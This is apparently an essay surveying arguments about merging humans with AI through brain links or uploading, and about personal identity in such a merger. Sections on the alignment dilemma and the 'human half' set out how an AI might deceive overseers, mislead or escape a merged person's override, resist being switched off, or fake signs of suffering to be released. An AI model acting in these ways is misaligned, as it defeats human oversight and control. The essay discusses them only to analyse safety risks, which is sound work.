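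Musk's shift from one claim to the other was only partial. His house cat remark shows that he was already thinking about obsolescence in 2017, and Vance's 2026 profile of Arbaugh reports that Musk still foresees humans and machines becoming one. But an argument for one claim doesn't support the other. Showing that a brain link would be useful if AI were friendly doesn't answer the objection that the link couldn't restrain a hostile AI.

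Musk has always said that timing matters. In 2017 he said that people would not want to develop superintelligence too far ahead of an interface that merges them with machines. At the time, he expected a device that people without disabilities could use in eight to ten years, depending on regulators and on how well the device worked for disabled people. That period ends in 2027, and Neuralink is still testing its implant on people with paralysis.

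Two professors of artificial intelligence told Verdict in 2019 that they saw no need to merge with machines. Toby Walsh thought that people should avoid competing with machines on speed and memory and should rely on social and emotional intelligence, creativity and adaptability, which machines lack "now and perhaps always". AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had not, so they no longer lack at least some kinds of creativity. Walsh's advice also addresses only the risk of people becoming obsolete. Noel Sharkey rejected Musk's premise and called the plan "ludicrous", on the grounds that AI is a tool and people decide how to use it. He thought strong regulation more sensible than putting things into our brains. Regulation doesn't rule out implants, but governments could start on it without waiting for advances in neuroscience.

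### Why Buterin and Ball think ordinary tools won't do

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, came to favour merging humans with machines after finding fault with two other plans. One was to have a single international body build superintelligent AI, but Buterin doubted that people would trust anyone with so much power. Twitter users aren't representative of humanity, but in all nine of his small polls there, a majority preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolise it.

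The other plan was to have many competing AIs, so that none could dominate. Buterin drew on his experience with Ethereum, whose developers try to prevent any one program from running most of the network. They reduced the leading program's share from above 70% to under 45%, but only through deliberate effort. He expected a balance among superintelligent AIs to be even harder to maintain, because the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead, and he thought humans would still be like pets to the AIs if the balance held.

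In a 2023 essay, Buterin proposed working on tools that enhance human thinking rather than replace it. He started with image editors in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a draft. Next would come brain-computer interfaces, which would cut the time for an exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, along with biological improvements to the brain. Eventually people might upload their minds. Buterin argued that if humans give feedback at every step of a decision, there is less reason to hand high-level planning to an AI, and therefore less chance that the AI does something people would hate. He also thought developers would be more receptive to "build this instead" than to "stop".

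The argument about feedback is sensible as long as the feedback isn't much of a disadvantage. But Buterin also expects that, without an extremely powerful world government, somebody will build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than we do, and he says that people using tools with their hands won't be able to compete with it. This also counts against most of his own steps, since only the last, uploading, would do away with the slow biological brain, as Chalmers thought would probably be necessary in the long run.

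Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, is less worried about hostile AI. In his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Humanity's Next Leap*, he predicts that everyone will soon have AI assistants equivalent to a ten-person company, then a hundred-person one, then a thousand-person one. He expects these assistants to deal with one another in ways that people can't follow in detail. He asks how humans can keep any collective grasp on such a world, and thinks that augmenting our brains is probably the only way to keep up with the "flood of information, invention, and complexity".

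Ball's main precedent is writing. Before people could write, they could hardly examine a long chain of reasoning, because they had no way to look back at the earlier steps. Writing made new kinds of thought possible without surgery. He expects the next change to come mostly from devices outside the skull, such as earphones that pick up the brain's electrical activity, and he allows that a better user interface might be enough. He also makes a good point that people know things they can't put into words, and that an AI that could read some of this knowledge from the brain would be a better assistant than one that had to rely on typed instructions.

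Writing differs from AI, though, because a notebook holds its owner's thoughts for them to examine and doesn't add conclusions of its own. Ball imagines an AI that reads the connections between ideas in someone's mind and, in a few seconds, produces the essay they intended. This would be very convenient, but the person would still have to read the essay at ordinary speed to find out whether they agreed with it. With a thousand such assistants, they would face the same flood of output that Ball wants people to keep up with. He admits that nobody knows whether augmentation would let us keep pace, and says only that humans may well lose their primacy if they don't try.

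### Three ways a brain link might help

People who write about brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) and AI safety often have different benefits in mind. niplav credits a 2021 post by the blogger Robbo with sorting these benefits into enhancement, merging with AI, and help with alignment.

Enhancement could mean improving people's memory, or letting researchers share ideas directly from brain to brain. The AI need not be connected to anyone.

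Merging is harder to define, but niplav proposes several designs. In one, the AI describes possible outcomes, the link reads how desirable the person finds each, and the AI pursues the ones that score highest. In another, people with implants do the long-term planning and the AI handles only short-term tasks, on the theory that an AI is most likely to go wrong when planning for the long term. These designs are more specific than anything in Urban's post, but in both the person works with the AI more than merges with it.

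Alignment aid uses brain data to help developers build AI with the right goals. One proposal in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* is to collect a large set of brain recordings, label each brain state with the associated values and traits, and train a model on the results. Another is to use BCIs to study how moral emotions arise. This approach only requires reading data from volunteers' brains, so everyone else could benefit without an implant. One difficulty is that the brain may not store ultimate goals separately from habits and from things people want only as a means to something else. niplav considers such separate storage unlikely.

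Each benefit requires a different device and a different degree of success. If merging is the only way to protect people, links must be good enough and common enough to let them take part in superhuman thinking. Efforts to aid alignment could succeed with a few hundred people in scanners. Enhancement could be valuable if it came early enough, even if it never brought anyone close to superintelligence.

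### Making people cleverer first

In the modest version of this position, enhancement wouldn't let people match superintelligence, but it might make them clever enough to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* calls this the "stepping-stone story" and contrasts it with an "end-state story", in which enhanced brains themselves become the superintelligent beings of the future. Biological brains would then have to compete with computers permanently, and the essay gives reasons to think they would lose. Neurons are slow and a head has room for only so many of them, so someone would have to stop everyone else from building more capable machines with no brain attached. The stepping-stone story doesn't require enhanced brains to outcompete computers, and making alignment researchers 10% better at their jobs would help.

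A difficulty with this view is that people who build AI would want to be enhanced too. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, accepts that enhanced humans would speed up both AI development and alignment research, so the effect on risk depends on which they speed up more. He roughly guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and supposed that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On those figures, the risk would be about 30% if superintelligence arrived 20 years later.

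If enhancement doubles the speed of everything, superintelligence arrives after 10 years, by which time researchers have done 20 years' worth of alignment work, and the risk is still 30%. If enhancement doubles the speed of alignment work but makes AI development only one and a half times as fast, the risk falls to about 23%. If it doubles the speed of AI development but makes alignment work only one and a half times as fast, the risk rises to 35%. McAleese stresses that his figures are very uncertain, but whatever the exact figures, the risk falls if enhancement speeds up alignment work more than AI development, and rises if it does the reverse.

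McAleese gives two reasons to expect the favourable case. First, developers might be able to build superintelligence by trial and error, whereas aligning it may take foresight, planning and mathematics, where cleverer people would have a bigger advantage. Second, cleverer people may be more likely to see why alignment matters. The first reason is plausible, but it weakens if alignment researchers also learn to work by trial and error, as McAleese recommends.

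The second reason looks doubtful. As niplav observes, the people now developing AI are already very intelligent. If they are making a mistake, their intelligence has not prevented it, and they lack something more like wisdom. On this view, an implant that raised everyone's intelligence but not their wisdom would make no difference on balance. Faster reading and thinking could help if AI developers just hadn't come across the right arguments, but few people in the field can have missed them by now.

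A company could help alignment research more than AI development by giving its implants only to people who work on alignment, a possibility that niplav raises for Neuralink. The company would need a large technical lead and considerable restraint. Musk's history gives little reason to think the two kinds of work can be kept apart, since he responded to the danger of AI by helping to found a company that develops it.

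Neurotechnology could also speed up AI without making anyone cleverer. Bain, McCay and Singh, in *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?* (2026), suggest that it will produce more brain data and better models of the brain, which AI researchers could then use. Shulman, in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023), raises a similar worry about copying whole brains into computers. Researchers might understand parts of the brain well enough to build human-level AI from the same principles long before anyone could copy a particular person. The effect may be small, since AI has so far advanced without much help of this kind, but it still counts against the stepping-stone argument.

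Enhancement might also arrive too late. Genetic changes to embryos take decades to have an effect, because the embryos have to grow up. Musk chose brain interfaces over genetics for this reason. Shulman thinks that enhancement in general could help with alignment if it were widespread before human-level AI, but that the available methods will probably yield little by then. McAleese doubts that the first enhanced researchers would be ready in time if AI progress is fast, and suggests recruiting more unenhanced researchers in the meantime.

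AE Studio's *The Neglected Approaches Approach* recounts that the software consultancy set out in 2016 to put its profits into brain-computer interfaces, partly to make people intelligent and wise enough to solve alignment. When AI began to advance faster than the company had expected, it started working on alignment directly, without waiting for the technology to enhance people.

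## The view that merger does not replace making AI safe

AE Studio switched from brain interfaces to alignment because AI was advancing too quickly. Many people who work on AI safety would have recommended the switch even if the company had had decades to work on interfaces, because they doubt that a brain link could do what Musk wanted. Cussins (2017) reported for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, that Musk had said a high-bandwidth brain interface "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how to keep an AI that is more capable than people from acting against them. The usefulness problem is that people could become obsolete. Safety researchers' objections are mostly about control, and someone could accept all of them and still want an implant to stay useful.

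Few of these objections have been published at length. niplav, who is not an alignment researcher, set out to write down the arguments that many people in the field seem to accept but have not published.

### Faster interaction with the same AI

"Merge with AI" is not yet specific enough to build or evaluate. Its proponents would have to specify which of the AI's decisions the person determines and what happens when the two disagree. niplav finds it worrying that a whole company is based on a vision with no clearly articulated path to success.

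Detailed proposals for merger usually describe a faster way to communicate. Journalists read Neuralink's plan that way from the start. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* describes a proposal to supplement slow, imprecise speech with a direct link, and Scientific American called Neuralink "essentially a communications system". niplav points out that a person at a keyboard can probably do everything to an AI that a person with an implant could, including correcting its answers, inspecting its workings and rating its plans. The implant makes this faster but adds no new way to give the AI good goals.

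Suppose a bank's trading AI has learned to hide its losses. A supervisor who asks about hidden losses through an implant gets the same false answer as one who types the question, but in a few milliseconds instead of two seconds.

Speed is more useful when the AI is trying to do what people want and sometimes gets it wrong. Some researchers have proposed "approval-directed" AI, which does whatever it expects its overseer to approve of. niplav suggests that an overseer with a brain link might follow such a system's reasoning in real time and notice if it were hiding thoughts inside innocent-looking ones. But the overseer would have to understand the reasoning as well as receive it, and any fixed gain in speed matters less as the AI gets faster.

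This objection works well against the brain links that companies are now trying to build. But it is about missing details, so a good enough proposal could answer it. It also has little to do with uploading, in which the person would become a program and would not need a fast connection to one. After collecting the arguments on both sides, niplav valued brain-interface research as a contribution to alignment perhaps 1.5 times as much as before, but still expected other work to achieve more.

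### The alignment dilemma

Merging with an AI does not make it safe. If the AI's goals are good for people, they are safe from it with or without a merger, but if it has other goals, merging connects a person to a system that is working against them. niplav concludes that merging helps with alignment only if the AI is already aligned or is not a "maximiser", a system that always takes whatever action best serves its goal.

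Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a similar point about the fashionable idea that humans and AI will work in teams. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he observes that a team will fail if its members have conflicting objectives. He thinks talk of teams is useful because it draws attention to the alignment problem, but that it doesn't solve the problem. He describes merger as an extreme form of teamwork, so it too would require humans and AI to have objectives that don't conflict.

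The dilemma assumes that the AI's goals are set before anyone connects to it and that connecting doesn't change them. A defender of merger can reply that being joined to a person might make an AI care about people.

One version of this reply is that a brain contains much information about its owner's values that the owner could never type out. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), mention that an AI might work out an uploaded person's goals directly from the uploaded brain, with the upload giving feedback. This could help a great deal with an AI that tries to do what we want but misunderstands what that is.

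The information would need to be fairly complete, though. Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which an AI learns most human values but not our liking for novelty. It might fill the solar system with minds that have the same blissful experience over and over.

An AI could also know what people value without caring about it. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that people can come to understand each other's values and still disagree with them. A con man who knows what his victim loves can use that knowledge to deceive him more effectively. Brain data would make an AI safe only if its developers already knew how to build an AI that uses the data on people's behalf, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

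If a merged AI depended on its human, that dependence would protect only what the AI needed from the person, which might be no more than a steady supply of approval signals. Dairy farmers depend on cows, and they keep them alive and well fed, but also fenced in. Another version of the reply, that a merged AI would look after its human for as long as it needed one, therefore doesn't rule out domination.

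Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further and reject the idea that AI is a separate thing that people must constrain. They argue that AI already helps to direct people's attention and frame their choices before they consciously deliberate, and that ordinary oversight can't address this early influence. They therefore want designers to treat a person and an AI as one cognitive unit in which each part constrains the other. The person would remain responsible for goals and value judgements, while the AI handled tasks such as recognising patterns in large amounts of data. They suggest requiring AI systems to justify their claims, say how uncertain they are and draw on a variety of sources, to keep users from unthinkingly handing over their judgement, which they call "cognitive surrender".

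This is sensible advice for designing chatbots, and it might slow gradual disempowerment. It is less convincing as an answer to the dilemma, because something has to make the AI accept a person's constraints. A chatbot accepts them because its developers trained it to and because it is too weak to do much else. If designers could make a superhuman AI accept them too, they would have solved most of the alignment problem without making the AI part of anyone's self.

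Gutoreva and colleagues also propose measuring how closely a person and an AI are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions, or how much you can learn about one party's decisions from the other's. Mutual information is symmetrical, so it would be just as high if the AI dictated every decision as if the person did. A high score therefore doesn't show that the pair is safe. Their second measure is how far the person's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions, which could at least identify someone who only ever repeats what the AI says.

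The dilemma's weak point is that it divides AI systems into the aligned and the hostile, when many real systems may be somewhere in between. For example, an assistant could nearly always do what its user wants but occasionally misread an instruction badly, and a closer link might help the user catch those mistakes. Merger would then add to alignment work, but it would still depend on other people having done most of that work.

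Some people might still need merger even if AI is aligned. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute distinguishes between AI that is safe and AI that is under control, and compares aligned AI to parents. A toddler with loving parents is fairly safe but doesn't run the household. Adults might be unhappy to live like that permanently, and might want to merge to regain some say in what happens. The dilemma gives them no reason not to, because it refutes only the claim that merger can replace alignment as protection against takeover. It has little bearing on gradual disempowerment or obsolescence.

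### Why an AI might remove its human half

Suppose someone has merged with an AI whose goal they don't share, and the person can override the AI's decisions. Each time they do, the AI achieves less of its goal, so it has a reason to get rid of the override. niplav calls removing the human a "convergent instrumental" strategy, meaning that it would help AIs achieve very different goals.

The AI could remove its human without killing them. It could persuade them to grant it more independence, mislead them about what it is doing, or move its important work to a computer that no human is attached to. The merged person might not notice any change.

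Russell makes the same argument about off switches in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argues that a superintelligent machine would take steps to prevent anyone from switching it off, even without fearing death, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. A person who can override an AI is a kind of off switch, and the AI would still have a reason to disable that switch if the person's brain were part of the system.

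This argument works only if the AI pursues a goal persistently enough to benefit later from removing an obstacle now. The goal must conflict with what the person would choose. The AI must also know about the override and have a way around it, and none of its other goals can outweigh the benefit of removing the override.

Rodney Brooks, who expected people to become robots, has objected to assumptions like these. He finds it incoherent that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society while pursuing a goal people gave it, yet not understand that it was causing them problems. Russell replies that the program might understand this. If the people who set its goal left out something they value, the program would see the effect on it but have no reason to count that effect as harm. Becoming more capable wouldn't change this, just as a self-driving car doesn't start refusing destinations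 whose street numbers are divisible by 17 when it gets better at driving.

Russell seems right that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but it doesn't follow that every intelligent system will try to remove the people who can interfere with it. His argument is about what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that humans have specified. He recommends instead building machines that are uncertain about what people want. If a person tried to stop such a machine, that would be some evidence that it was doing the wrong thing, which would give it a reason to let itself be stopped.

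Today's AI systems only partly meet the assumptions. Developers train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, which need not produce a system with a single goal for the world. A chatbot that suggests a recipe has no long-term project for its user to obstruct. Agents that carry out tasks over many steps fit the assumptions better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face treated a barrier as something to get past, but one incident doesn't show that such agents have goals that last beyond their current task.

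The argument is therefore best read as a conditional prediction. If developers build AI that pursues its own goals over long periods, and merge people with it before learning how to align it, the human half will be an obstacle to those goals. That is a good reason not to rely on an override to keep a merged person in charge, but it doesn't establish that every AI would try to remove the override.

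### What write access adds

The simplest safety argument is that a hostile AI could hijack a person through the link, though this applies only to links that can write to the brain.

niplav doubts that it would be enough to restrict what the AI may write to the brain, perhaps to a small amount of information in one region, because signals that enter one region can affect others. We have some defences against manipulation through speech because our ancestors faced it for a very long time, but they never had to defend against signals sent straight to neurons. Tight restrictions would also make the link less useful and reduce the closeness that was supposed to make it a merger.

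One fair reply is that AI can already influence people through their eyes and ears, and that machines change what their users choose. niplav accepts that AI could still influence people this way if the links were read-only. For example, an AI that understood the tools people use to inspect it could arrange its workings so that the tools seemed to show it suffering in confinement, to persuade someone to let it out. This trick would work just as well on an inspector without an implant.

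Still, someone who reads a suspicious message can close the laptop and ask a friend about it. If an AI instead altered the person's judgement directly, the new opinion might have no obvious source, and they would have no particular reason to ask about it.

None of this is a reason to oppose medical implants that write to the brain. A device that restores sight needs write access, but it doesn't need to be connected to a superhuman AI. The danger comes from giving write access to an AI that nobody has aligned. A person who merged with such an AI would be worse off than someone who merely lived in the same world as it, because they would have given it access to the judgement they need to resist it.

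### A small brain attached to a large one

In all these arguments, a person and an AI might remain separate minds. A supporter of Musk could object that a true merger would leave only one mind, so no separate AI could be hostile to the person or remove them.

Richard Price argued that merging with AI doesn't make it safer in an essay he posted on the research-sharing site Academia.edu soon after Musk explained his plans for Neuralink. A small cortex wired to a vast external brain would still need a way to control that brain, and the wiring doesn't provide one. *Iaraka River leaf chameleon* (MacLeod, 2017) reproduces part of the discussion that followed the essay.

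Price granted that the combination might be conscious as a single mind. We suppose that the cortex and the limbic system share one consciousness, so he thought it reasonable that a third brain, connected in the right way, would share it too. His argument still holds, because sharing a consciousness doesn't determine which aims prevail. A smoker who is trying to quit has only one consciousness, but may either keep the resolution or give in to the craving. If the third brain had different aims from the other two, then whenever its aims prevailed, the merged person would experience the outcome as their own decision, even though the third brain had determined it.

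Musk's supporter could object that Price is wrong to ask whether the cortex controls the rest, since nobody worries about whether the left half of the brain controls the right. That would be a good objection if the merged mind as a whole wanted roughly what the person had wanted. But the AI would do most of the thinking, and it would lack the common origin that keeps the parts of a brain working together. Someone would still have to align the AI by making sure that its aims were good.

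MacLeod, an anthropologist, thought that Price's question might be a straw man. The most promising brain models he knew of were attempts to model flies and mice, and he expected that AI of that kind would not cause problems of control for a long time. AI has since advanced by a different route and caused such problems, which undermines his reply. He also argued that nobody could build a link between brains and machines without first understanding how consciousness is unified. If so, merger is further away than Musk hoped, which weakens the case for relying on it.

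### Brain surgery as a safety measure

Russell is more open to brain links than the many critics who say they won't work. He describes two main technical obstacles. It is difficult to attach and power a device in brain tissue, and we know almost nothing about how the brain carries out higher thought, so engineers don't know where to connect the device. He isn't convinced that either obstacle is insurmountable. Researchers used to think they would have to decode the brain's control of the arm muscles before anyone could operate a robot arm by thought, but it turned out that the brain largely solves the problem itself by learning to use whatever it is connected to. He thinks it entirely possible that the brain could learn to use extra memory in the same way.

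He objects to a plan under which people couldn't safely refuse brain surgery. If they have to undergo it merely to survive a threat from their own technology, he writes, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line". His objection doesn't apply to someone who wants an implant in order to walk, or out of curiosity.

Musk might well agree that it was a mistake, since he turned to brain links only after deciding his warnings had failed. He could add that regretting a mistake doesn't undo it, and that people sometimes need unpleasant remedies for dangers they should have avoided.

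Russell and Musk disagree about whether developers can still change how they design AI. Russell wants them to abandon fixed objectives. According to Air Mail's *The View from Here*, he has been saying since the 1990s that a relatively straightforward change of approach would reduce the risk, but hardly anyone listened. This lends some support to Musk's pessimism about persuading developers, but it doesn't support his remedy, because if they keep ignoring Russell, the AI connected to the implant will still have the fixed objectives he warned about.

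### Merging without a separate AI

The safety arguments are weakest against forms of merger that don't join a person to an independent AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that engineers could in principle extend a brain with artificial parts that work the way the brain does and gradually integrate with it. Someone who became more intelligent in this way might keep roughly human values. Attaching programs very unlike a brain might instead change how the original brain worked and what the person cared about. This is a reason to prefer brain-like additions over the AI systems that companies now sell, which weren't designed to work like a brain.

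Uploading would also avoid the need to align a separate AI, at least at first. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider it the most promising way to enhance people as a response to AI risk. Researchers could record everything that happened in an uploaded brain and change any part of it without surgery, and the upload could run on faster hardware with no biological part to slow it down. Uploads that protected us from dangerous AI would be useful whether or not they were conscious or really the same people as the originals.

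But Sotala and Yampolskiy don't think uploading could replace making AI safe. They expect AI will eventually outperform uploads at everything, because engineers can design it to be easy to modify, whereas brains didn't evolve to be. Competition among uploads might also change their values in ways we would dislike, as the ones most willing to alter or copy themselves outnumbered the rest. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore see uploading mainly as a way to gain time. If a team of alignment researchers became the first uploads and ran a hundred times as fast as other people, they could do a century's work in a year. They would also have enormous power over everyone still thinking at ordinary speed, so they would have to be extremely trustworthy.

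This plan is coherent, and it answers the objection that merger is underspecified better than anything Musk has proposed, but it depends on uploading arriving before superhuman AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy present an analogy for each side of that question. Yudkowsky compares uploading to upgrading a living bird until it can carry passengers, which is much harder than learning how flight works and building a Boeing 747. On the other side, someone who knows no architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. In 2014 it was hard to say which analogy was better. Since then, engineers have built AI that proves new theorems but have not uploaded anyone, which favours Yudkowsky's analogy.

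## The view that a merged successor would not be us

Some critics accept that merging with machines might be technically possible, and might even produce beings that no AI could dominate, but they doubt that those beings would be us or that we have good reason to become them. Uploads could help to protect other people even if the originals were dead, but someone who uploads in the hope of surviving needs the upload to be the same person.

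### Schneider on surviving a merger

The philosopher Susan Schneider shares many of the aims of transhumanism, a movement that wants to use technology to free people from human limits such as ageing, but she doubts that merging with AI would achieve them. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which gradually enhances all of a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud over five years. Even if the procedure is medically safe and nobody misuses the technology, the customer may not survive it. Philosophers call a property essential if a thing can't lose it without ceasing to exist. If Merge removes one of the customer's essential properties, buying it amounts to suicide, even if the being that emerges is very intelligent.

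A merged successor could fail to be us in two ways. If AI can't be conscious, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with chips would leave what philosophers call a "zombie", something that acts like a person but has no experiences. Schneider gives this warning in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*. The successor could also be conscious but someone else, as your identical twin would be.

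Schneider thinks experiments could help show whether chips can support consciousness. In her "chip test", surgeons use chips to replace tissue in parts of a patient's brain that support conscious experience. If the chips could not support that experience, the patient should lose some of it and be able to report the loss. A man with a chip in his visual system might say that everything had gone grey.

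The man's report also comes from his brain. If the chip did everything the old tissue did, including helping to produce his speech, he would say he saw colours whether or not he did. The test could therefore expose a bad chip, but it couldn't show that a good one preserved consciousness. Turner and Schneider see a similar problem with identity. A copy with all your memories will believe it is you, so they don't expect its behaviour to settle whether it is.

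Schneider's confidence that merger would kill has varied. Robitzki, in *Scientist*, quotes her 2019 *Financial Times* article as saying that as people add chips "there will be a point at which you end your life". Her chapter with Turner instead recommends "metaphysical humility", because philosophers disagree too much for anyone to know whether radical enhancement would extend a life or end it. This weaker claim is much easier to defend and is enough to support the chapter's practical advice. Turner and Schneider want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements disclose the controversy about identity, as drug companies disclose medical risks. They also advise people to add devices to healthy brain tissue without replacing any of it.

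### Replacing a brain 1% at a time

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) describes a case that shows how theories of personal identity differ. Every month, surgeons replace 1% of the brain of a man called Dave with a silicon circuit. Each circuit responds to its neighbours exactly as the old tissue did, so Dave's behaviour never changes. After 100 months, he has no biological brain left.

One theory holds that a person is an animal and survives for as long as that animal stays alive. Weber points out in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that, on the standard version of this theory, the brain isn't essential to the organism. Dave's heart still beats and his body still digests food, so the animal survives and Dave with it. If the surgeons then moved his thinking to a data centre and let his body die, then on this theory Dave would die too.

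Other philosophers think a person is, or depends on, a particular brain. Turner and Schneider describe a version in which thought can't transfer to a different material. On this view Dave dies, although it is hard to say when. Losing 1% of his brain presumably doesn't kill him, since people survive small strokes, but by month 100 he is dead. Chalmers notes that a defender of this view could say Dave dies gradually.

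Weber also thinks our survival may depend on the brain, but argues that a brain could slowly turn from tissue into silicon and still be the same brain. A car remains the same car when a mechanic replaces a worn part, but it would be a new car if the mechanic replaced every part overnight. Weber thinks this is because the state of a lasting object has to come mostly from its own earlier state, a relation that philosophers call immanent causation. A new part belongs to the object only after it has worked alongside the older parts for a while.

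Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. The model fits Dave's case if the units are months. If surgeons replace one part a month, only three parts are new at once, so established parts contribute 97% of what produces the brain's next state. At five parts a month the figure falls to 85%, and at ten to 70%. If surgeons replaced every part at once, the figure would be zero, and Dave's brain would have been replaced by a different one.

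The three months are only an assumption, and nobody knows how long a silicon neuron would take to become part of a brain in the relevant sense. Weber also accepts that either there is an exact rate of replacement above which Dave dies, or there are rates at which there is no fact about whether he lives. This is awkward, but we already have to say something similar about cars and trees, so it isn't a special problem for uploading.

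On the psychological continuity view, people survive if their later memories, beliefs and character develop in the right way from their earlier ones. Dave easily meets this condition if silicon can support a mind at all. Some philosophers add that a person must be able to connect the events of their life into a story. Dave can do that as well as before, since his thinking hasn't changed.

Kurzweil holds a more specific version, that a person is a pattern. He compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which lasts for years although the water is always different. On this view, Dave survives because his pattern is intact.

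Schneider's main objection is that more than one thing can have the same pattern. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to transfer him into an android. After the scan, he finds he is still in his old body and still dying. The android has his pattern and his legal identity, but it is plainly not the man in the scanner. Schneider concludes that a pattern isn't enough, and that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time.

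She thinks that adding this requirement to the pattern view would rule out surviving any kind of uploading. That seems right about Jake's scan but too hasty about Dave, whose brain never jumps from one place to another. Turner and Schneider also object that a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas a mind exists in time and makes things happen. A believer in patterns can answer that people are like running programs, which do have physical effects, such as heating a laptop.

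Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should care about the psychological connections between ourselves and future people, whether or not those people are strictly us. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of your brain into two bodies, and both people wake up with your memories and character. They can't both be you, because they are two different people. Yet it would be odd to think the operation as bad as death, since either half on its own would have counted as your survival. On Parfit's view, Dave has about as much reason to look forward to month 100 as anyone has to look forward to their life eight years from now.

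Parfit's view also offers Jake some comfort, because the android will carry on his projects and remember his childhood. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, Olson (2022) asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it couldn't move us into a computer. Jake doesn't think so. Chalmers similarly thinks that a perfect twin who outlived him might be some consolation, but much worse than surviving himself.

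### Chalmers's reply and its limits

Chalmers is fairly confident that Dave would survive, and his argument is the main reply to Schneider. He starts with Dave's consciousness, which could vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay throughout the replacement. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny component would take Dave from full consciousness to none, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. If it faded, halfway through Dave might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. He would be badly wrong about his own experience although his mind was working normally. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that Dave's consciousness would probably stay as it was.

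Chalmers imagines that a man called Dave has his brain replaced with machine parts over a series of operations. If Dave's consciousness continues throughout, he has one unbroken stream of consciousness from the first operation to the last, which Chalmers takes to be an extremely strong reason to think that he is the same person. Chalmers adds that our brains replace their matter over the years anyway, so a theory on which the surgery gradually kills Dave may imply that we are all gradually dying. He is less sure about destroying a brain and running a copy. He leans towards thinking that people would survive this, but he would hesitate to try it.

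The argument about fading consciousness makes Schneider's zombie less likely without ruling it out. Someone who thinks only living tissue can be conscious will expect Dave to be wrong about the sunset, because on that view the silicon producing his words has no experiences to report. Chalmers also predicts that most people will stop worrying once their friends and relatives have had partial replacements and seem normal. He is probably right, but this shouldn't reassure us much, because the friends would seem normal whether or not they were still conscious. If the procedure did destroy consciousness, a whole society might adopt it without finding out.

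A more serious limit is that Dave gets no smarter, because his circuits only do what his neurons did. People who merged with AI for protection would do it to become more capable. Chalmers says that people could also survive gradual enhancement, as long as each stage is reasonably continuous with the one before. But in that case he can't argue that the person's mind is unchanged.

Suppose each monthly upgrade preserves 99% of what remains of Dave's original memories, habits and concerns. After 100 upgrades he has about 37% of them, and after 300 about 5%. He may still have survived, since we call a woman of seventy the same person she was at seven even if she has little in common with that girl. But if Parfit is right that these psychological connections are what matter, Dave has less reason to care what happens to the resulting being the more upgrades it has had.

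Schneider, in *The Future of the Mind*, raises the same worry about someone who gets a chip for working memory, years later gets another that connects them to the internet, and keeps adding more. Turner and Schneider suggest that machines might even take over the story of a person's life. Some wearable cameras take pictures throughout the day, which can be edited into a narrative. If software does the editing, the wearer may end up with a biography instead of an autobiography. On the theory that people have to construct their own stories, that could weaken the wearer's identity without anyone operating on their brain.

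### Deciding without knowing

Philosophers are not close to agreement. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professionals, in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity and 17% towards a biological one. The survey included a question about a machine that destroys your body and builds a duplicate from new matter, though none about uploading. On the duplicate, 38% leaned towards calling it survival and 31% towards calling it death.

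The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that we can decide whether to upload without settling the metaphysics. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he compares the choice to a wager. You gain an enhanced life if uploading works, but you die if John Searle is right that a computer simulating a mind doesn't have one. Agar expects that people who can afford to upload will also have access to biological treatments that keep them healthy for a long time. They would be risking a good life for a somewhat better one, which he thinks is irrational as long as there is a real chance that Searle is right.

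This is a strong argument against uploading out of curiosity or ambition, but it assumes the person would otherwise have a good life. Jake had a tumour and little to lose. Someone who expected a hostile AI to kill everyone within a few years would be in a similar position, and might sensibly accept a 50% chance of surviving the upload. The wager is therefore a weaker argument against merger when the danger from AI is greater. Even then, the upload would have to be safer from the AI than the body was, and a mind running on a computer is not obviously harder for an AI to attack.

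### Agar on human standards

Agar's larger argument would apply even if we were certain to survive. He calls enhancement radical if it raises important abilities far beyond what is possible for humans today. He objects to it because he thinks some experiences and ways of living are valuable for members of one species but not of another. Much of what people care about depends on having roughly human abilities. For example, friends need to find each other interesting, and climbing a mountain is an achievement only for someone who might have failed.

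On Agar's view, a mother has good reason to refuse an enhancement that would make her children's conversation about as interesting to her as a hamster's squeaking is to us. She knows she won't regret the enhancement, because she will have far more absorbing things to think about. But her later approval would come from standards the enhancement had given her, so it can't show that the choice was good by the standards she has now. If later approval were enough, it would justify taking any drug that made people delighted to have taken it.

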